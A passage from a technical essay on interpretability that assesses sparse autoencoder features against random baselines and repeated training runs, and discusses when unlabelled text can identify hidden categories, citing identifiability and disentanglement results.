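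The list is limited to concepts that Mistral-Small mentioned when it described passages of text. Madsen and colleagues say these mostly cover the passages' subject matter. Typing errors and British spellings help predict words but are not subject matter, and Guide Labs presents them as discoveries from the unnamed channel.

The same limit applies to more important discoveries. Guide Labs asks where in AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, one might find the insight behind its move 37. Experts had not expected that move, so a list of concepts drawn from existing writing about Go would probably not have included the idea behind it. If a language model developed an idea that nobody had written about, the model would have to represent it in the unnamed concepts, in the remainder, or in a concept named for something else.

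## Checking learned features against chance and repeated training

An interpretability score means little unless we know what a meaningless set of categories would score on the same test. We also need to know whether a second training run from a different random start would produce the same categories. Ren and colleagues reported neither check for latent types. Other researchers have run both on sparse autoencoders, which also combine reconstruction with sparsity.

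Researchers usually fit these autoencoders to models that have already been trained, and each token can have several features of different strengths. The results below are therefore better evidence about the checks than about latent types.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes a hidden state x and computes an activation z for each feature, which is zero for most of them. The decoder has a direction d for each feature. It rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its activation (plus a constant, left out here):

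x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The standard loss is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity loss. Features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the earlier hidden state (0.9, 0.3) with activations of 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. A single feature with direction (0.95, 0.32) can rebuild it almost exactly with an activation of 0.95. If hidden states like this one are common, giving them their own feature lowers the sparsity loss.

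This original design is called ReLU. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each token. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature.

### Scoring a feature by its description

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers use language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 200 random features from each autoencoder as follows:

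1. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages in which the feature was most active, and asked for a short description.
2. They collected 50 passages in which the feature was active and 50 random ones in which it was not.
3. They gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and asked it which of the 100 passages activated the feature.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would get 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in a passage and the language model judges whether the right tokens are marked.

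A description that is too broad can score well on this test because the inactive passages are random, as in Huang and colleagues' example of the neuron for "2000". The test also doesn't use the decoder, so it doesn't measure how the feature affects the model's output.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each sample by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. The autoencoders had the same number of features and the same sparsity as the data. The researchers counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

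In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The recovered features were nearly all common ones. By a rough calculation, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature activity in this dataset, so learning the others does little to reduce a reconstruction loss. But rarity doesn't fully explain the missed features, because BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered only three of the 3,200 features even when all were equally common. Both still explained 67% of the variance by using other directions.

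The result for TopK shows that the data contained enough information to recover many more features than the other designs did. TopK also did best on a second artificial dataset, whose features were correlated and arranged in hierarchies. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs. In another artificial test, with few features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found an agreement of 0.87 between a TopK decoder and the true features, compared with 0.30 for random directions. Autoencoders can therefore learn real features, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that they have done so.

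### Freezing part of the autoencoder at random

For real text, Korznikov and colleagues used hidden states from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Their autoencoders had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active on each token in the main comparison. They trained each design normally and then in three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions stay at random values, but the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active.
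- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, so each feature responds to a random pattern in the hidden state. The autoencoder can still learn the activation thresholds and the decoder's directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The encoder learns freely, and the directions can move as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Besides measuring interpretability, the researchers ran a probing test and an editing test. The probing test picks the feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a simple classifier on that feature alone. A harder comparison uses the best five features. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how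 often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

Here are the results for BatchTopK:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

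According to the paper's summary, the baselines match full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but no single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 on probing came from the frozen decoder, which did much worse at editing, and the 0.73 on editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. The frozen encoder had a much lower interpretability score, with about 30% of its features above 0.7.

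Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on variance explained. Many of the gaps were surprisingly small, however.

### Are the features at fault, or the tests?

A near-tie with a random baseline could mean that the trained features are no better than random ones, or that the test measures something the baseline could still learn. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Chanin made two damaged versions of a published autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the features. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

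| Version | Probing, five features | Interpretability | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability, because both tests use only the encoder. Korznikov and colleagues let the encoder train while the decoder was frozen, so an autoencoder with a frozen decoder can do well on these tests by learning a good encoder. The near-ties on them are weak evidence of whether the frozen decoder's directions are meaningful.

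The fully random version did clearly worse on every test, so the tests can detect a complete lack of learning. But it still scored 0.694 on interpretability, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The trained version scored 0.790, and its lead of about 0.10 over the fully random version is a better measure of what training achieved than its lead of 0.29 over guessing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction being within its reach is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and conclude that its features can align with meaningful ones only by luck. This rules out an exact match, but a direction can move a long way without breaking the rule:

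new direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × target

If the start and the target are at right angles, the new direction has a similarity of 0.8 with the start and 0.6 with the target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 reflects a great deal of learning. Raising the required similarity with the start from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the possible similarity with the target to about 0.31. The editing score then fell from 0.728 to 0.681, still close to the fully trained score. This result supports their view better than the original near-tie did.

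Some other ties are uninformative. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 on the editing test, because the intended fact would never change and the other facts would always stay the same. At layer 19 of Gemma, full training scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test probably didn't work there for any of them.

Interpretability scores are also noisy. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times and calculated that, with 1,000 features per score, two scores should differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be treated as real. With 200 features, as in the frozen-baseline study, a gap of 0.03 is near the limit of what a single comparison can detect.

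The tests can even rank a worse autoencoder above a better one. Chanin used the true features of artificial data to build a perfect autoencoder, then scored it on a test of removing misleading correlations. Of 35 trained autoencoders, 11 ranked above it. Probing did much better in the same check, but automated interpretability could not be checked this way because the artificial features have no meaning in words.

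The disagreement is clearest for TopK, which recovered far more true features than the other designs in the artificial data. On Gemma, however, its frozen versions came about as close to its trained version as the other designs' frozen versions did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage is specific to artificial data, but it could equally be that the tests used on Gemma can't detect it.

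The near-ties are stronger evidence against the tests than against the features, but the results on artificial data are direct evidence against the features. Korznikov and colleagues say their work is not a verdict on sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend training the three baselines alongside every new design, with several random starts, and comparing the results separately for each test.

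### Features of untrained language models

Another baseline randomises the language model rather than the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained an autoencoder on the randomised model, and scored 100 of the autoencoder's features by fuzzing.

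In the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models. A control version used a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the vectors for two uses of "telescope" were unrelated. Its scores were near chance.

The control suggests that random models score so well because their features are easy to describe. Even a random network usually gives repeated uses of "telescope" similar hidden states, and a feature that responds only to "telescope" is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that the features of random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer, while those of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The trained models had therefore learned something that the random ones lacked, but the interpretability score didn't measure it.

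### Training twice

Random baselines test whether features are better than chance, but not whether they are the only good ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

Feature 12 in one run has no particular connection to feature 12 in another, so they had to match the features first. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

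Two training runs shared only 42% of their features with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, and 30% with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the others. The 0.7 similarity threshold for a match is somewhat arbitrary, but most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly different.

Agreement across training runs was higher for ReLU than for TopK, even though TopK did best at recovering known features in the artificial data. A design can be repeatable without being accurate, for example by producing the same errors in every run. Agreement also increased with longer training and decreased with more features.

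Features without a match in the other run were harder to interpret on average, but some had very good descriptions. One responded to "the" and other common words in formal and legal text, and its description scored 0.91. The most similar feature in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect one of several reasonable ways to divide up the same hidden states.

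Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but as groups they cover similar regions of the space in each run. Similarly, two people can describe every point on a map using different directions, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

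Raw similarity scores also need to be compared with chance, because with enough features to choose from, even a random direction will have a fairly similar partner. In a small model of arithmetic with 128 dimensions, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an average similarity of 0.73 between the features of different runs, 2.44 times the level expected for random directions (about 0.30). The reconstruction loss had levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but agreement between runs kept rising for over 1,000 epochs, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early.

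### More data and the same scores

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much text is needed to train an autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's method to match each one to an autoencoder trained on 500 million. The table gives percentages of features for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agreed, and "shared" means both similarities were also high enough.

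| Tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 | 85.3 | 47.3 |

The usual test scores changed much less. In one ReLU version, the interpretability score was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million, so someone looking only at that score would have little reason to suspect that the features were so different.

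Having the same partner is weak evidence that two features mean the same thing. In one matched pair, the 5-million-token feature responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematics, code and lists.

The percentages may also overstate how well the features would reappear from a new random start. Ghosh and colleagues give the index numbers of three matched pairs, and in two of them the number is the same in both autoencoders (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). With at least 16,384 features, this would be very unlikely unless both runs began from the same random weights. If they did, some features may match because they stayed close to their shared starting point.

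They also prove that the two versions should agree as the amount of data grows, if training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. Training on more data can't determine whether the solution is unique, which is a question of identifiability.

### Running the same tests on latent types

The simplest random baseline for sparse latent typing would replace the trained type classifier's weights with random numbers. Adding a constant to the score for type 0 could keep that type's share of tokens at about 38%. One would then list the most common tokens in each type, as Ren and colleagues did, and ask people to name the types without telling them which classifier produced each one. One could also score the types from both classifiers against the entity labels in ACE.

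Even a random classifier would often give repeated uses of "Kabul" the same type, so it would help to measure how many different words each type contains, much as Heap and colleagues did for features.

The encoder needs a baseline too, because the typing losses helped shape its hidden states. If those losses arranged the hidden states into clear groups, even a random classifier might produce sensible types. The comparison should therefore also include random classifiers on the encoder that Ren and colleagues trained on the same news articles without typing.

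Freezing the random classifier and training everything else would be a less useful test, because BERT could learn to adjust its hidden states to suit the random weights, much as an autoencoder's encoder can adapt to a frozen decoder. So if the trained types only matched that baseline, this would not show that they were meaningless.

To test repeatability, one would train the model twice, with different random starting values for the classifier, type vectors and decoder, and run both versions on the same new text. Type 0 has the same role in every run, so it doesn't need matching, but it should be scored separately because agreement about commas and "the" could hide disagreement about other tokens.

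Suppose both runs keep the same 100 tokens and divide them among three types:

| | Run 2, type 1 | Run 2, type 2 | Run 2, type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, type 1 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Run 1, type 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Run 1, type 3 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

Comparing the type numbers directly gives an agreement of only 2 + 16 + 0 = 18%, but the numbers are arbitrary. One could instead start with the largest cell, which pairs type 3 with type 1 (36 tokens), and then take the next largest available, which pairs type 1 with type 2 (20). That leaves type 2 with type 3 (2), for a total of 58%. The best pairing does better by giving up the 20:

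- type 3 with type 1: 36 tokens
- type 1 with type 3: 18 tokens
- type 2 with type 2: 16 tokens

The total is 70%. Three types have only six possible pairings to check, but 63 types have far too many, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the two runs were unrelated but their types had the same sizes, the expected number of tokens in each cell would be its row total times its column total, divided by 100. The best pairing of those expected counts gives 16 + 16 + 4 = 36%. The share of the possible improvement over chance is therefore

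(70 − 36) / (100 − 36) = 53%

With many types and a small sample, the best pairing would also pick up chance matches, so the chance level would be higher than this formula gives. Shuffling one run's types among the tokens, matching again, and repeating this many times would give a better estimate. The correction also deals with collapse, because two runs that each gave every token a single type would agree completely both before and after shuffling.

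The overall figure can still hide differences between types. One way to measure them is to divide, for each pair, the number of tokens in both types by the number in at least one. The first pair shares 36 of 44 tokens (82%), and the other two share 18 of 42 (43%) and 16 of 44 (36%). If a pair had to share at least half its tokens to count as reproducible, only one of the three types would qualify, even though the runs agree on 70% of the tokens. The rest of the table shows that the other two fall short because run 2 split type 1 from run 1 almost evenly between two of its own types. If people could name both halves, the disagreement might only mean that one run had drawn a finer distinction.

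## When text can determine hidden categories at all

When two training runs produce different features, as they did for sparse autoencoders, the data may fit both sets equally well. Statisticians study this possibility under the name "identifiability". Suppose that hidden categories generate text in some assumed way. The categories are identifiable if no other set, generating text in the same way, would produce exactly the same text statistics. This definition assumes unlimited text and perfect training, so more text or better training can't make unidentifiable categories identifiable.

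### Why the type numbers are arbitrary

Every model with unlabelled types fails the strict definition, though harmlessly, because types can swap numbers without changing how well the model fits the text. In sparse latent typing, for example, swapping types 5 and 12, along with their type vectors and classifier weights, leaves the decoder's input and all four losses unchanged. Only type 0 has a fixed number, because the sparsity loss treats it differently from the others. The other 63 types can be numbered in 63! (about 2 × 10⁸⁷) ways, all of which fit the text equally well.

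In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) call this label swapping. They call a model identifiable if label swapping is the only ambiguity, and "identifiable" has that meaning from here on.

### Two clues are too few, but three can be enough

Suppose every word has one of two hidden types, and we record yes-or-no clues about each word, such as whether the previous word is "the", whether the word ends in "s", and whether the next word is "of". Suppose also that the clues are independent of one another within each type. The unknowns are the share of words in type 1 and, for each clue, the probability of a "yes" in each type.

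With two clues, there are 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 unknowns. Unlimited text would give the exact frequencies of the four possible outcomes, but these add up to 1, so they supply only three independent numbers. Here are three different solutions that fit the same text:

| | Share of type 1 | "Yes" to clue 1 (type 1, type 2) | "Yes" to clue 2 (type 1, type 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
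| B | 50% | 95%, 5% | 70%, 30% |
| C | 64% | 72.5%, 10% | 72.5%, 10% |

In A, both clues are "yes" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%. B and C also give 34%, and all three solutions give 34% for two "no" answers and 16% for each mixed pair, so these probabilities don't determine even the sizes of the types.

With a third clue, there are 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight outcomes give seven independent numbers. Suppose the third clue has the same probabilities as the first two, which are 80% and 20% in A, and 72.5% and 10% in C. Any two of the clues still have the same joint frequencies in A as in C. But all three are "yes" 26% of the time in A and 24.4% of the time in C, so we can now use the text to rule one of them out.

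The unknowns can be worked out directly. Let π be the share of type 1, and let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the differences between the types in the probability of a "yes" to each clue. Then:

- the covariance of clues 1 and 2 is π(1 − π)d₁d₂, and the other pairs follow the same pattern
- the average product of all three clues' deviations from their means is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃

In A, the three covariances are all 0.09 and the triple average is 0. The triple average can only be zero here if π = ½, so each d² is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The d's are therefore all 0.6 or all −0.6, depending on which way the types are numbered.

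Counting unknowns is only a rough guide, however. If the third clue were equally common in both types, d₃ would be zero and the clue would not help distinguish the types, even though there would still be seven numbers for seven unknowns. Allman and colleagues also cite a case that the statistician Leo Goodman described. With three types and four yes-or-no clues, there are 14 unknowns and 15 independent numbers, but the distributions that the model can produce vary in only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many solutions fit the same data.

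### The general result

Allman and colleagues built on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. To apply it, one divides the observations into three groups and counts the possible outcomes in each, κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃. With r types, nearly all solutions are identifiable if

min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2

Two types and three yes-or-no clues just meet the condition, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 and 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. For a larger number of types r, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no clues are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up, so 13 clues are enough for 64 types. If each observation is a whole word from a large vocabulary, three observations are enough for 64 types, because 64 + 64 + 64 = 192 is more than the required 2 × 64 + 2 = 130.

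The result requires the observations to be independent within each type, every type to occur, and the number of types to be known in advance. "Nearly all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so choosing the probabilities at random has zero chance of producing one. The useless third clue is such an exception. A nearly useless clue isn't, but it might take an enormous amount of text to learn anything from it.

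The theorem can apply to neighbouring words in a sentence even though they are not independent. In a hidden Markov tagger, three consecutive words are independent once the tag of the middle word is fixed. Allman and colleagues use this to prove that the frequencies of three-word sequences determine nearly all such models, provided that the vocabulary is at least as large as the number of tags. English easily meets that requirement with 45 tags, so the low accuracy of hidden Markov taggers on the Penn Treebank must have some other cause.

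The theorem doesn't cover sparse latent typing. That method's decoder also receives the hidden states and the preceding words, so the types don't have to account for the connections between words.

### An impossibility theorem for continuous factors

Separate research, mostly on images, tries to find several hidden factors at once, such as an object's size and position. A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one of the learned numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

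Suppose two independent factors determine a film review: how positive it is and how formal it is. The proof constructs a rival pair of factors in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Convert the percentiles to values from a standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve.
3. Rotate the pair. A cloud of independent normal values is perfectly round, so it has the same distribution after any rotation.
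4. Reverse steps 2 and 1, to return to the original scales.

If the factors are normal to begin with, only the rotation matters. A rotation of 45° (with one axis flipped) turns a positivity of 1 and a formality of 0.2 into

(1 + 0.2)/√2 = 0.85 and (1 − 0.2)/√2 = 0.57

If positivity rises to 1.5, the new factors become 1.20 and 0.92. Both have changed, so they are entangled with the original factors. Like the originals, the new factors are independent and normal, and a second model could undo the rotation and generate the same reviews with the same probabilities. Any method must rely on the reviews alone, so it can't determine which pair is the true one. Infinitely many rotations would work, each giving a different pair.

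The theorem as it stands doesn't apply to discrete types. The rotation requires continuous factors, and a type can't vary continuously from "noun" to "verb". Step 1 also fails, because a factor with only two values has only two percentiles.

Some mixing is still possible with discrete factors. If two independent factors are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, one could replace the second with a factor that is 1 exactly when the original two differ. The new pair is also independent and evenly split, but its second member depends on both original factors. This substitution relies on equal probabilities. If the factors are 1 with probabilities of 30% and 40%, the four combinations have probabilities of 12%, 18%, 28% and 42%, and any reshuffling of them would change the distribution.

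The more general argument carries over completely. If two models give every possible text the same probability, no amount of text can distinguish them. Solutions A, B and C for the two clues are a discrete example.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure in real data, and that this structure might lead some models to the true factors in practice. To look for signs of this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the method's main penalty raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random start. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

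### What next-word prediction might recover

Two recent papers reach more positive conclusions about language models. In the first, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that text arises from hidden discrete concepts, such as topic, tense and sentiment. The concepts can depend on one another in any way. Each setting of all of them, c, produces a context x and a next token y:

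p(x, y) = sum over all c of p(x | c) × p(y | c) × p(c)

Under this formula, the context and the next token are independent once the concepts are fixed. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because anything in the context that helps predict the next token must count as a concept, even if people wouldn't normally call it one. For example, if a story mentions "Abdullah" and the name is likely to come up again, topic and tense aren't enough to predict it, so the name itself would have to be one of the concepts.

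The proof compares two formulas for the same probability. By Bayes' rule, any setting c satisfies

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y)

A language model computes

log p(y | x) = f(x) · g(y) − log Z(x)

where f(x) is the final hidden state, g(y) is the output vector for token y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Liu and colleagues average the first formula over the concepts that go with y and set it equal to the second. Subtracting the equation for one reference token from the equations for the others removes Z(x). If the last term of the first formula makes almost no difference, solving for the hidden state gives

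f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x) for every c] + b

Here A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector, so the hidden state is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concept settings.

The approximation needs three main conditions, besides a model that has learned the true next-token probabilities:

- **Diversity.** Enough tokens have output vectors that point in different directions. A model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state needs 4,097 such tokens.
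- **Near-certainty.** The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- **Similarity.** The probabilities of the concepts change very little from one of these tokens to another.

A further technical condition limits how much the next token can change the probabilities of the concepts once the context is known.

Even if all of this holds, each log-probability is for a combination of values for all the concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The probability that a text is in the past tense is the sum of the probabilities of 512 of these combinations, which a linear operation on their logarithms can't compute.

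Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, address this problem by requiring the context alone to almost determine every concept, while keeping the same account of how text arises. The uncertainty about how the concepts occur together then nearly disappears, and the hidden state becomes a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts. For ten yes-or-no concepts, the mixture contains 20 log-probabilities instead of 1,024.

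A linear mixture of log-probabilities can be separated in more than one way. The hidden state (0.9, 0.3) is 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1), but it is also 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (1, −1). Without more information, either 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.3 could be the log-probabilities (up to a constant). The 2026 paper acknowledges that the problem has many solutions and adds a sparsity loss to choose among them. Mathematicians have proved that sparsity can make the solution unique under certain conditions, but the paper doesn't show that language models meet them. It also warns that several sparse solutions may fit equally well and that some may represent noise.

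### Testing the theory

The 2025 paper begins with artificial data, in which the hidden variables are known. As the theory predicts, linear classifiers became better at identifying the hidden variables from the model's representations as the number of observed variables increased, because the data then contained more information about the hidden ones.

Liu and colleagues tested real language models with word pairs for 27 concepts, such as male and female, singular and plural, or English and French. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the hidden states of the two words in a pair, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sides. The direction of the difference matched the classifier for the same concept much better than the classifiers for other concepts. The match held when they computed the difference from one half of the pairs and trained the classifier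 on the other, but not when they shuffled the labels.

This is good evidence that the models represent these concepts in a roughly linear way, as other researchers had already found. It doesn't test whether text determines a unique set of concepts, because people chose the 27 concepts and labelled the pairs. A model could represent all 27 linearly and a rival set just as well.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each concept. On the largest model in this test, the average correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.77 across four kinds of autoencoder. The highest single correlation was 0.995, for the difference between pronouns and possessives. That concept has so few examples that they advise caution about it elsewhere in the paper. A close match can easily occur by chance when there are few examples and many features to choose from, so a baseline with random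 features would have helped.

The method in *Concept Component Analysis* reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, it often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. These results suggest the method may be somewhat better. They are weak evidence for the theorem, because the method also differs from ordinary sparse autoencoders in other ways, such as how it normalises features.

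### Could real text meet the conditions?

The diversity condition is easy to check, because anyone with the model can inspect its output vectors. It will probably hold for most models.

Near-certainty is much less plausible. After the word "The", a text could still have almost any topic or sentiment. Sarcasm can leave the sentiment unclear even at the end. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker's intent may never appear in the text. Nobody knows the true concepts, so researchers can't measure this uncertainty directly.

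In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues use an indirect measure. They convert the outputs of the 27 classifiers into probabilities that add up to 1, then subtract the largest from 1. The 5% quantile of the results is 0.747, so in 95% of cases the most probable concept had a probability of about 25% or less. They describe 0.747 as small, although the theory requires a value close to 0.

They also estimate the error in the theorem by multiplying the size of the logarithm of this value by the differences between concepts. The largest product is 0.086, but this is weak evidence that the error is small, because the logarithm shrinks as the uncertainty grows. With an uncertainty of 0.01, which is much closer to what the theory requires, the same difference of 0.294 would give 0.294 × 4.6 = 1.35. The measure also approximates the real quantity poorly because it treats the 27 concepts as competing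 alternatives, although a word can be both plural and French.

The similarity condition is a deeper problem because ordinary words seem to violate it. "Goal" and "vote", for example, usually come from texts on different topics. If words did satisfy the condition, knowing the topic would hardly help a model choose between them.

This difficulty also appears in the proof in *Concept Component Analysis*. The proof uses the similarity condition to show that an unwanted term shrinks to zero, but the same bound applies to the term that contains the concepts, which the theorem is meant to preserve. Suppose the concept probabilities for two tokens differ by 0.001 (half the sum of the absolute differences), and no concept setting has a probability below 0.001. Both terms are then at most 2 × 0.001 × 6.9 = 0.014. In the limit, the hidden state could be nearly constant and still satisfy the theorem.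 The theorem doesn't show that the unwanted term shrinks faster than the concept term, which it would need to do to be informative.

Researchers could test the independence assumption for any proposed list of concepts by training one program to predict the next token from the concepts alone and another to predict it from the concepts and the context. If the second predicted better, the list would be incomplete. Both theorems also apply only to the final layer, whereas researchers often look for concepts in the middle layers.

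### Four ways to miss the right categories

Identifiability is only one of the things that can go wrong. Liang and Klein (2008), in *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning*, divide the errors of programs that learn grammar from unlabelled text into four kinds:

| Error | What goes wrong | Would more text help? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | The objective favours categories other than the desired ones | No |
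| Identifiability | Several sets of categories are equally good under the objective | No |
| Estimation | The training text is too small a sample | Yes |
| Optimisation | Training stops at a solution that isn't the best | Sometimes |

To study approximation error, Liang and Klein started a hidden Markov tagger from the linguists' tags and then trained it on the text without the tags. The likelihood of the text rose, but the accuracy of the tags fell as the tagger picked up reasonable patterns that didn't match the linguists' categories. The linguists had tagged words like "stock-index", which describe a following noun, sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, while the tagger tended to group them all with the adjectives. A tag that originally covered only the symbol "#" soon came to cover mostly proper nouns such as "Oct." and "Chapter", because they also come before numbers.

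They then generated artificial text from a hidden Markov model, so that the tagger could represent the correct solution. With 500,000 examples, training reached about 90% accuracy whether it started from almost uniform probabilities or from the correct solution. With less text, the almost uniform start did worse. More text therefore reduced optimisation error as well as estimation error, perhaps because the real patterns stood out more clearly from the noise. Together with the result of Allman and colleagues, this suggests that approximation error is a major reason these taggers do badly on real English.

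Types are not identifiable when a model allows too many of them. If the text comes from a model with ten types, a model with eleven can split any one of the ten in two without changing the probability of any sentence. Researchers usually don't know how many types there should be, and nothing suggests that the 64 used in sparse latent typing is the true number.

The four kinds of error also help classify the failures of typing objectives. Sparse latent typing hid every token when the sparsity weight was too high. This was probably an approximation error, since the combined losses seem to have favoured that solution. If the losses are equally low whether "language" has one type throughout a passage or three, that is an identifiability error. The artificial language with two kinds of noun showed an optimisation error, because some runs found the right answer and others got stuck.

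Comparing the final losses of several runs can help identify the problem. If two runs find different types but reach the same loss on new text, the objective probably can't distinguish between them. If one run's loss is clearly higher, that run probably got stuck. If every run finds the same types but they don't match the desired ones, the problem is probably the objective. The test isn't conclusive, since two runs could get stuck at equally bad solutions.

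### Unique categories need not be understandable

A proof that text determines the categories does not show that people can understand them. *Concept Component Analysis* defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values correspond to "a distinct, human-interpretable semantic attribute", and its theorem is about human-interpretable concepts only because of this definition. The proof uses the probabilities of the concepts but not their interpretability, so it would work equally well for an incomprehensible variable with the same probabilities.

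In an extreme example, we toss a coin for every word in a dictionary and put the heads in type 1 and the tails in type 2. We then generate text by choosing words at random from the two types in strict alternation. If "telescope", "although" and "seven" are in type 1, each of them is always followed by a type 2 word. The frequencies of three-word sequences determine the two types completely, except for which one is numbered 1, and a good program would recover them on every run. But nobody could tell what the words in type 1 have in common, because they share only the result of a coin toss.

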